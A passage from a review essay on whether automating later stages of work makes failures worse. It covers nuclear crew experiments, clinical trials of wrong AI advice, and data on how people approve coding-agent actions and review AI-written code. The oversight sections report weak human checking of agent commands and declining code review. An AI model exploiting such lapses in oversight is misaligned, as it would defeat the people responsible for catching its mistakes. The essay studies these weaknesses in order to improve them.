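Most participants in these experiments were students with a few hours' training on a simulated task. A nuclear operator has years of practice, works in a crew and follows written procedures, and any of these might help when automation fails. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts too, so experience does not protect people completely, but that finding alone doesn't show that experts do worse when the failed system is more automated.

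Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study how people run nuclear plants, have made this objection since 2018. They accept that the routine-failure trade-off may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in an afternoon, but doubt that it is useful for understanding complex work.

### Four experiments out of 18

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used participants who were not students. Calhoun and others (2009) had military personnel plan routes for drones, which was not their usual work. Cummings and Mitchell (2007) also recruited military personnel, for a futuristic task that partly matched their experience. The other two experiments gave professionals something close to their normal work. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested air traffic controllers, and Sarter and Schroeder tested the airline pilots in the icing study.

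The table gives the meta-analysis's values for the four experiments, along with those for two nuclear experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning scored the same way. The values are again Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 to +1.

| Experiment | Routine performance | Take-over performance | Side tasks, automation working | Side tasks, after a breakdown | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
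| Calhoun and others | −0.82 | – | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder | +1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| First nuclear experiment | +1 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Second nuclear experiment | 0 | – | – | – | 0 | +1 |

The contrast is clearest for routine performance, where the four experiments from the meta-analysis average about +0.05 and the other 12 with a routine value average about +0.66. For failures, only Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment has a take-over value, so the four experiments provide little evidence about whether experts cope equally well whatever the degree of automation.

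The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look, because the method counts non-significant differences as ties and some of the groups were very small. Calhoun's experiment had six participants, and Cummings and Mitchell's had three at each level of automation. Metzger and Parasuraman had 20 controllers use an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The controllers tended to do worse with the aid when it was unreliable than by hand, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.14).

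The table also omits the best evidence for the trade-off among professionals, which is that wrong commands made Sarter and Schroeder's pilots perform worse. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves class that study, which dealt with icing, as complex work in a full-scope simulator. Their objection therefore applies much more strongly to take-over performance than to wrong advice.

### Nuclear crews and a valve that stuck open

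*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the trade-off with licensed nuclear operators. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they reanalysed data from a 2002 experiment at a laboratory in Halden, Norway. That experiment is the second nuclear one in the table.

Nuclear operators follow written procedures for what to check and which equipment to operate. A computerised procedure system can take over some of this work. Eight crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant, once without this automation and once at each of three increasing levels of it.

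Skraaning and Jamieson later described the scenario in more detail, in a 2024 rejoinder to their critics. It had three phases:

1. For about half an hour, the crew tested the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves, which control the larger relief valves. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to close it with a separate block valve.
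2. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as a leak, brought the relief system into use. The crew now had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.
3. The reactor shut down automatically, which set off the relief system and exposed the stuck valve again.

Each crew went through four versions, with a different valve failing and a different disturbance each time. The researchers measured how quickly and how well the crews responded, as well as their workload and situation awareness.

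The degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although the trade-off predicts that it should fall. But when the operators rated how far out of the loop they felt, they reported more difficulty in carrying out the procedures as automation increased, which fits the trade-off.

Jamieson and Skraaning emphasise the awareness result, which they say accounts for 30% of the variation in the scores. That figure comes from a test for a steady rise across the four conditions, which gave *p* = 0.01. For the operators' ratings, the talk reports 20%, but this comes from a test for any difference between the conditions. The corresponding figure for awareness can be worked out from the published *F* statistic (2.68, with 3 and 63 degrees of freedom):

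share of variation = (3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63) = 0.11

The share is 11% after removing stable differences between operators. By the same measure, automation affected how out of the loop operators felt more than it affected their awareness scores.

### Was it a proper test?

In their 2020 reply, Wickens and colleagues argued that the experiment could not support such strong conclusions. Their main objection was that the valve had failed, not the procedure system.

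Jamieson and Skraaning's later account complicates this. The open valve meant that the conditions for the next step were not met, so the automation could not proceed and gave the crew no further help with that step, even though nothing in the procedure system was broken. From the crew's point of view, this resembles a small take-over. It is a reasonable test of whether people who rely on more automation cope worse when a situation exceeds the automation's abilities, but not of how they cope with wrong advice or a complete breakdown.

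Jamieson and Skraaning have not classified the event consistently either. They entered the crews' performance as routine in their 2018 table, but in the paper on the experiment they treated it as performance under failure and said they had no measure of routine performance.

Wickens and colleagues also objected to this missing measure. The objection is fair, because the trade-off predicts a benefit from automation as well as worse handling of failures, and an experiment can't test the benefit without routine measurements. It matters less for the handling of failures, because the crews' responses to the valve could have shown whether more automation made them worse at it.

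The first nuclear experiment in the table, run in 2002 in a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF, measured both routine performance and performance under failure. More automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on performance under failure, awareness or workload. This is weak evidence that automation can improve routine work without making failures worse, because the published statistics imply only six participants, if each used all three degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning said in their talk that the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, although the talk's summary table lists them as licensed operators. The participants also worked alone and did not have to use the automation.

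### Knowing what matters and knowing what is happening

Wickens and colleagues also rejected the awareness measure. After each scenario, operators rated from one to six how important process parameters, such as pressures and temperatures, had been, and the researchers scored whether each rating agreed with the judgement of plant experts. Wickens and colleagues argued that these scores partly reflect general knowledge of the plant and don't show whether operators knew its current state.

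General knowledge cannot easily explain why the operators' scores rose with more automation, though, because the same operators worked with every degree of it. Unless the rise was due to chance, something about the more automated conditions must have caused it.

The objection that operators never had to report current values is harder to answer. In the 2024 rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson explain that they wanted to avoid freezing the simulation because doing so can disrupt the work. An earlier Halden method used eye tracking to record whether operators looked at important parts of the displays, and its scores correlated moderately with a freeze-question test in two studies (about 0.5 in size). The researchers designed the importance ratings to capture some of the same information with less effort. But those correlations validate only the eye-tracking method that the ratings replaced.

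Skraaning and Jamieson make a better argument when they object to a double standard. The 2014 meta-analysis accepted indirect measures of awareness, such as following a wrong diagnosis, so its defenders can't consistently dismiss an indirect measure only when it points the other way. The consistent response is to give both results less weight. Read that way, the nuclear experiment shows that crews with more automation were better at judging what had mattered, but it doesn't show that they knew more about the plant's state when the valve stuck.

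Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' feeling of being out of the loop deserved more weight because it fits the trade-off. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the feeling could reflect unfamiliar automation, a dislike of automation or the researchers' influence. People can feel out of the loop and still do the job well, and these crews showed no measurable loss of performance. Their ratings are still a reason to look for problems over a longer period, because discomfort might eventually lead to missed signals or slower responses.

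### Eight crews and a missing effect

Eight crews are too few to establish that automation makes no difference. In a comparison of two conditions, each crew's change between them is one data point. With only eight, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an average change only if that change was at least slightly larger than the standard deviation of the changes, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

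Jamieson and Skraaning replied to the criticism in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. Their 2024 rejoinder repeats the main statistical evidence from that reply. When they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, the degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). They put the power of this analysis at 0.94, which means a 94% chance of detecting an effect of a given size. The rejoinder does not state that size, so we can't tell how small an effect they ruled out.

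The larger analysis still answers much of the objection. If automation had a large and consistent effect on these crews, that analysis should have shown some sign of it.

A relief valve stuck in every version of the scenario, so crews may have expected the fault after the first version. That could have made it easier to handle, because earlier experiments suggest that people cope worst with a failure they have never met. Skraaning and Jamieson note that the crews did not simply learn the solution, since some discovered the block valve early, some late and some never. This shows that the task remained difficult, but the crews may still have expected the fault.

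The reply shows that the experiment did not test wrong advice, complete breakdowns or awareness of current values. But the reply does not explain away the finding that licensed crews showed no performance loss when they had to deal with a problem the automation could not handle. Wickens and colleagues reach a similarly limited conclusion, writing that whether the trade-off applies to complex systems in real work "remains an open issue for further research."

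### The dispute over what counts as a failure

The argument resumed in 2024 in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. The target article, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, sorted failures by how they come about. Fifteen commentaries followed, then the rejoinder. These are the article's four categories, with examples that Skraaning and Jamieson take from a commentary by Mumaw:

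| Category | How the failure comes about | Aviation example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | Part of the automation or its equipment stops working properly | Ice on the instruments deprived a Midwest Express crew of reliable airspeed readings |
| Systemic failure | The automation works as designed but meets unsuitable conditions, or hides a fault elsewhere | A working automatic system concealed a component failure on an Air Transat flight |
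| Interaction breakdown | The design makes the automation's behaviour hard to see or understand | An Asiana crew met an unexpected or hidden mode |
| Human or organisational slip or misconception | Someone switches the automation off by accident, or has not learned how it works | An Eastern Airlines crew disengaged the autopilot without realising it |

The nuclear experiment with the stuck valve tested an automation failure only if automation can fail by reaching the limits of its design, as well as by breaking. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Framing Automation and Human Error* that, for operators, any loss of support or erroneous behaviour is a failure of the automation, whatever its technical cause.

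A definition of automation failure can also become too broad to test. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) discusses how the concept reaches its limits as researchers include more of the surrounding organisation. Skraaning and Jamieson share part of this concern. If every bad outcome in a workplace counts as an automation failure, an experimenter cannot tell which failure to stage or what result would count against a prediction.

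The cause of a failure matters less for testing the trade-off than what the person receives. Endsley made a related objection in her commentary, that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the various categories of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that they are now collecting this evidence for systemic failures in nuclear plants.

Contributors to the special issue agreed on one weakness of past experiments. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and placed 93 failure events in the new categories, but found only two studies that used a systemic failure. Loft, another commentator, admitted that experiments, including his own, typically present failures at random and in fixed numbers. People then cannot learn when the automation is likely to fail. In the aviation and defence settings he had observed, people often knew which situations the automation handled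 badly and could prepare to intervene. This could help experts cope better than students, at least with foreseeable failures.

Working in a crew could help too. One operator may lose track of a valve while a colleague notices it, and an experiment on students working alone cannot detect this. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, proposes studying how whole systems of people and machines, rather than individuals, respond to failures. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argues instead that human factors researchers should mainly specify how the display shows what the automation is doing.

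The disagreement matters in practice because regulators use this research. Xing and Hughes Green, who wrote about nuclear regulation in the special issue, agreed that simple laboratory experiments generally do not predict how people perform with automation in complex control systems.

### Real systems on a single scale

Jamieson and Skraaning questioned ranking real systems by degree of automation in their 2018 response to David Kaber, who had helped develop the ten-level scheme used in earlier take-over experiments. By their account, Kaber agreed that experiments on levels of automation had given inconsistent results and that the models might not describe how operators behave in complex systems, but he still wanted to refine the models because they were convenient and designers had nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning thought the underlying concept was faulty and that adding detail would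 not fix it.

In a 2013 report for the American aviation authorities, a working group on cockpit automation described several airlines whose policies had at first defined rigid levels of automation. In practice, pilots could switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features separately and in many combinations. The airlines concluded that the features did not fit a single scale of levels, and let pilots choose a suitable combination instead.

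The Halden researchers had a similar problem with a 1998 experiment. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios as high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from the number of automatic devices involved and how long each was active. The results varied so much with the formula that the two researchers could have justified almost any classification.

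These cases count against using the degree of automation to compare whole cockpits or power plants, but less so against using it to compare two versions of one aid. For example, a hospital can test diagnostic software that recommends a treatment against a version that doesn't, and it doesn't need to rank all its equipment by degree of automation to interpret the result.

### What a decisive study would need

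No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have settled the question with professionals. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) compared two levels of automation during a simulated nuclear emergency, but it examined workload and trust. *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness. The Halden result for situation awareness was the opposite, so the direction of that effect is uncertain even within nuclear control.

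The Halden researchers are now testing operators one at a time in a smaller laboratory. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, says the purpose is to find out how systemic failures affect people and what might help them. IFE (2024), the Norwegian institute that runs the laboratory, scheduled a talk on the second experiment for the project's May 2025 meeting. The experiments use automation already built into the simulator. They could show whether systemic failures cause trouble, but testing the trade-off would also require varying the degree of automation.

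A decisive study would compare at least three versions of one aid. The first would describe the situation, the second would also recommend an action, and the third would also carry it out. Participants would be professionals who had used their version long enough to know how it usually behaves. The researchers would measure routine performance, then present wrong advice, a missed case and a complete breakdown separately. In some runs, they would freeze the simulation just before the failure and ask participants for the current values.

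The greatest obstacle is finding enough crews. A crew can be surprised by its first failure only once, so each aid would have to be tested with different crews. If the true difference between two aids were as large as the delay that Griffiths and colleagues found in students (a standardised difference of 0.46), researchers would need about 75 crews for each aid to have an 80% chance of detecting it. According to the NEA, the OECD's nuclear agency, one licensed crew took part in the Halden laboratory's studies in 2022 and seven did in 2023. At seven crews a year, comparing two aids would take more than 20 years.

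Researchers might get data more quickly from regular training. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, already collects data from licensed operators' training scenarios as well as from the Halden experiments. If plants built the same automation failures into those scenarios and randomly assigned crews to different versions of an aid, researchers could pool results from many sites. The crews would work in a familiar control room with their usual colleagues. They might still expect trouble, since training exercises usually contain some, so the first failure would have to come during a session that seemed to be about something else.

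## Evidence from AI advisers and AI agents

Doctors and programmers who use AI are much easier to recruit than licensed nuclear crews, so experiments with them could be large enough to test whether failures of later-stage automation do more harm. Most studies so far have tested only whether wrong advice from an AI system does harm at all.

### Placing AI systems on the four stages

Most of the systems in this research are language models, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that generate text in reply to a request. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a computer's command line, which it uses to carry out a task over many steps. On the ward, the common uses would fall on the stages like this:

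| What the system does | Latest stage it reaches | What is left for the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the patient's record | Information acquisition, or information analysis if it also interprets the record | Diagnose, choose a treatment and give it |
| Suggests a diagnosis | Information analysis | Choose a treatment and give it |
| Recommends a treatment | Decision selection | Accept or reject the treatment, then give it |
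| Orders the drug after the doctor approves | Action implementation | Approve or refuse |
| Orders the drug unless the doctor stops it | Action implementation, at a higher level | Notice the mistake in time |
| Orders the drug alone | Action implementation, at the highest level | Notice the effects and reverse them |

Programmers already choose between arrangements like the last three. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a setting in which Claude makes the permission decisions and safeguards check each action before it runs. A third setting skips the permission checks.

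Some newer classifications blur the boundary that matters most here, between analysing information and selecting a decision. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) sorts AI uses into automation, augmentation and collaboration. "Augmentation" covers both information and recommendations, so it includes systems on both sides of that boundary. "Collaboration" is a sustained exchange in which person and system each build on the other's contributions, and it does not clearly fit any of the stages.

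### What is different about AI advice

Designers built older aids to stay at one stage. A language model can summarise the record, name a diagnosis and recommend a drug in a single answer, and it may do so even when the doctor asked only for the summary. The stage therefore depends partly on how the doctor words the request. This makes the trade-off harder to test, because an experimenter comparing a description with a recommendation has to keep the recommendation out of the description.

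Value judgements can be difficult to keep out of a system's output, even when it gives no explicit advice. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that descriptions aren't neutral, because they can favour some goals and values over others. For example, software that flags a patient as "high risk" relies on someone's judgement about how much risk counts as high.

Language models also give reasons for their advice, even when it is wrong. If the ward's software mistakes internal bleeding for septic shock, it can fluently explain how the low blood pressure and fast pulse fit that diagnosis. The explanation might make doctors more likely to accept the mistake, or it might give them reasoning to find fault with. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the first effect plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

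Evidence on explanations from other kinds of AI is inconclusive. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

The errors themselves are also harder to foresee. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, list several properties that matter, three of which bear on this:

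- Variability: the same input can produce different outputs. Two doctors who ask about the same patient may receive different diagnoses.
- Stability: a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. Rewording one line of the history might change the recommended drug.
- Robustness: performance may fall off sharply, rather than gradually, for cases unlike those the system was built for.

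The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. But experts seem to have the advantage of knowing which situations older automation handles badly, and if the paper's argument is right, AI users may lose that advantage. A doctor is less likely to learn when a language model will be wrong if its mistakes follow no pattern a person can recognise.

### Police or medical help: a recommendation against a flag

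The experiment that comes closest to testing whether the stage of AI advice matters predates ChatGPT. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

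The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as African-American or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. One group of participants had no AI advice. The other four had advice from a biased or unbiased language model, given as either a recommendation or a flag. The recommendation told participants what to do, such as call for police help, while the flag told them only that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence. Both forms were based on the same model output, so the experiment compared decision selection with information analysis.

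The researchers made the biased version by training GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,000 short example sentences. It then favoured the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

Participants without AI advice treated the groups alike. When the AI gave biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose summary didn't mention religion. For non-experts, the odds ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. None of these differences was significant when the AI gave biased flags instead.

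Adam and colleagues also measured how closely participants followed the model. The figures below show how many times higher the odds of calling the police were when the model's output favoured doing so.

| Participants and model | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
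| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

An odds ratio of 1 means that the advice made no difference, so the biased flags had almost no influence. In both groups, the difference between the biased model's recommendations and its flags is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence on racial disparities is less firm. For clinicians judging African-American men, the odds ratio was 1.54 with recommendations and 1.12 with flags, and a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a *p* value of about 0.25 for the difference. The same calculation for Muslim men gives about 0.03.

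This result supports the claim that wrong advice does more harm as a recommendation than as a description, and it comes from larger groups than those in the experiments on icing and aircraft identification. It was also a hard test of the claim, because the instructions linked a flag for violence almost directly to calling the police. Having participants choose the response themselves should therefore have added little protection. One reason it still helped may be that "risk of violence" doesn't specify how likely violence is, so participants had to decide whether the risk was high enough to call the police.

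The recommendations and flags differed in other ways too. When the model favoured medical help, the recommendation groups saw a recommendation to call for it, while the flag groups saw no flag. "You should call for police help" is also a stronger statement than a note about risk. Either difference could have made the flags easier to disregard, regardless of the stage of automation.

Ignoring advice does harm when the advice is good. Flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model, and non-experts hardly used its flags. The routine-failure trade-off would lead us to expect this, but the experiment can't show how much participants lost. It measured disparities and agreement with the model, not whether decisions were correct, and even an unbiased model can be wrong about a particular caller.

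### What later studies have varied

Research with newer language models has varied how advice is explained, when it appears and what accompanies it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares explanation formats in radiology, on the grounds that earlier studies mostly examined whether the diagnoses were correct and neglected how explanations affected doctors' decisions. All of these formats explain a suggested diagnosis, so a difference between them would reflect how advice is presented within one stage of automation.

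When advice appears seems to matter. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it first, and physicians deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of a warning shown beside AI advice. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other physicians (95% confidence interval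 1.4 to 13.9).

The rating came from three other language models, so the physicians who saw it had more evidence as well as a different display. The trial shows that an added check can help people deal with wrong advice. Because both groups received the same recommendations, the trial can't show how much harm those recommendations did or whether plain descriptions would have done less.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* is closer to the descriptive side of Adam's comparison, since it gave radiology residents estimates of breast cancer risk. It found that more training strongly protected residents from automation bias, though the sample was only 20 residents. It did not test recommendations about what to do next, so it cannot show whether those would have misled the residents more.

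### How much harm wrong advice does

Trials that vary whether advice is correct while keeping its form constant give the best measurements of the harm. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for one such trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

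| | All recommendations unaltered | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

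The physicians had reason to be careful and were free to ignore the system, so this is good evidence that training and choice do not prevent automation bias. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice made doctors perform worse than they would have alone or only took away the benefit of right advice. It also can't show whether the stage of automation matters, because both groups received the same kind of help, mostly with diagnosis.

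Some studies do include that baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below the level without AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased responses markedly reduced the gain.

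The largest losses come from a mammogram study by Dratsch and others, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
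|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists resisted them about twice as often as the least experienced, but still rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. This result is relevant to the dispute over experts because reading mammograms is radiologists' ordinary work. However, the study did not compare stages of automation.

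The suggestions were BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for findings in breast imaging. Clinicians use the categories to decide on follow-up, so a suggested category partly describes the finding and partly indicates the next step, which again mixes the stages.

Results from written cases and staged readings may not hold in a clinic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks, and tested an aid that offered suggestions during a simulated consultation. It also cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. So the benefit side of the trade-off needs testing with language models too.

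### Approving what an agent does

When an agent asks permission to act, the person's answer is the last human check. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026. The company thinks manual review can become habitual, which its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

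A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped checking, because most requests are probably safe. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a user who blocks every dangerous command and a user who blocks none would differ in their approval rates by only 0.1 percentage points. Telling them apart requires a record of what people do with the dangerous commands.

Anthropic ran a test of that kind. According to a blog post by Hyrax, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The Berlin life-support experiment found no such decline, but its longest run was only 20 correct diagnoses.

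At that rate of checking, a second human step would help very little, because about 75% of mistakes would still get past two independent steps, compared with 86% past one. Whether an agent describes a problem or proposes a command would then matter less than whether anyone actually checks its output.

A system that acts without human approval can still be checked. Auto mode replaces the person's check with a machine's, and in this test the more automated arrangement let through far fewer dangerous commands. Nobody would expect the trade-off to hold, though, when one system has a much better safety device than the other. The company also sells the product it was testing, and testers may be less careful than developers whose own files are at risk.

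People seem to intervene more at the planning stage. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual commands. Users may instead reject more plans because they often want a different one, while few care which command the agent uses to list a folder. The difference in rejection rates would show more careful reading only if plans and commands were equally likely to deserve rejection.

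Many users eventually stop approving actions one by one. In a February 2026 report on Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users used fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more sessions used it in over 40%. According to JC AI Wiki's summary, the interruption rate also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes experienced users as letting the agent proceed and interrupting when something seems unusual.

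That would be a move from approving each action to supervising a system that acts unless stopped. People who dislike working this way may give up before their 750th session, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that individuals grow more trusting with practice. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reproduced by The Greek Courier, notes that the default settings required approval for every action, so part of the change may be users adjusting the product to their preferences.

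Interruptions show that someone was watching, but not whether they stopped the right actions. A 9% rate could mean that users catch most of the agent's mistakes, or that they miss most of them and often interrupt for other reasons. The data also don't measure how well users take over when an agent fails. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and a programmer whose agent breaks down after 45 minutes has to continue from code she has never read.

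None of this evidence compares stages of automation. An experiment could do so by showing programmers the same mistake from three agents: one that only explains a fault in the code, one that also proposes a repair, and one that makes the repair. It would then count how many mistakes the programmers fail to correct in each case.

### Reviewing twice as much code

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague can review and approve before it becomes part of the product. When an AI system writes the change, a person can therefore still check it, provided they have time.

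*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose technical head had asked them to double their output with AI. It analyses 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

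Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The shares understate the change because the volume of pull requests grew so much. If the volume and review figures cover the same periods, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore did about as much careful work as before, but it was spread over more code.

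He and colleagues found that AI-written changes were no less likely to receive a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month. AI-written changes also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. So reviewers do not appear to have been less careful with changes because an AI wrote them. Human review declined across the whole company, which suggests that the volume of changes drove the decline more than trust in the AI did. This differs from the complacency described in the laboratory studies, though mistakes can get through either way.

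Comparisons of review speed depend heavily on what researchers hold constant. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than human ones, and suggested that the agents' requests may be narrower in scope. He et al. adjusted for the size of the change and found that agents' requests were merged more slowly.

The company's rough measures of quality held steady. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it reveals little about what happens when the AI is wrong, because nobody knew which changes contained mistakes. The measures also miss outages, code that becomes hard to maintain, and defects that no one has noticed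 yet. The study also did not compare tools that recommend code with tools that write and submit it.

Results from other projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and this rate stayed stable throughout. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already lower than other people's in early 2024, at about 50%, so the agents can explain only part of the gap between the two groups.

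Reviewers also delegate parts of the review to AI. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found AI in use at every stage of review. A quarter used it to decide which changes deserved attention, and 79% used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments that a person then checked, and between 13% and 23% let it comment on its own.

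Reviewing code through an AI summary weakens the argument that each remaining human step offers a separate chance to catch a mistake. A reviewer who reads the code may notice that it deletes the wrong records, but one who reads a summary instead will probably miss this unless the summary mentions it. A model similar to the one that wrote the code may also miss the error when summarizing it. The log would record a human approval whether the reviewer read the code or the summary.

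## Designing systems that keep a human in the loop

A person who approves code without reading it is only nominally in the loop. To involve people more, designers can leave some stages of the work to them, or automate the same stages but change what people see, how they train, or when the system offers help. Most of these measures have some experimental support, and all have drawbacks.

### Choosing which stage to automate

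Where it matters that people can take over from the automation, the 2014 meta-analysis advises keeping them involved in both choosing and carrying out actions. Slides on the website of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, similarly suggest automating diagnosis rather than decision making, and using a lower level of automation rather than the highest. According to the slides, this reduces the harm from automation's failures but also reduces its benefits.

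Which tasks to leave to people depends on which failure matters most. If the main concern is that the automation will break down, the evidence mainly supports keeping people in practice at carrying out actions, for example by having nurses set some infusion pumps by hand every week. If the main concern is wrong advice, there is better evidence for leaving the choice to a person, especially if choosing makes that person look at fresh evidence.

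Leaving a choice to a person makes little sense when they have no time to make it. An airbag, for example, would be useless if the driver had to approve its deployment. Bragg and colleagues made the same exception for a pilot in a stall.

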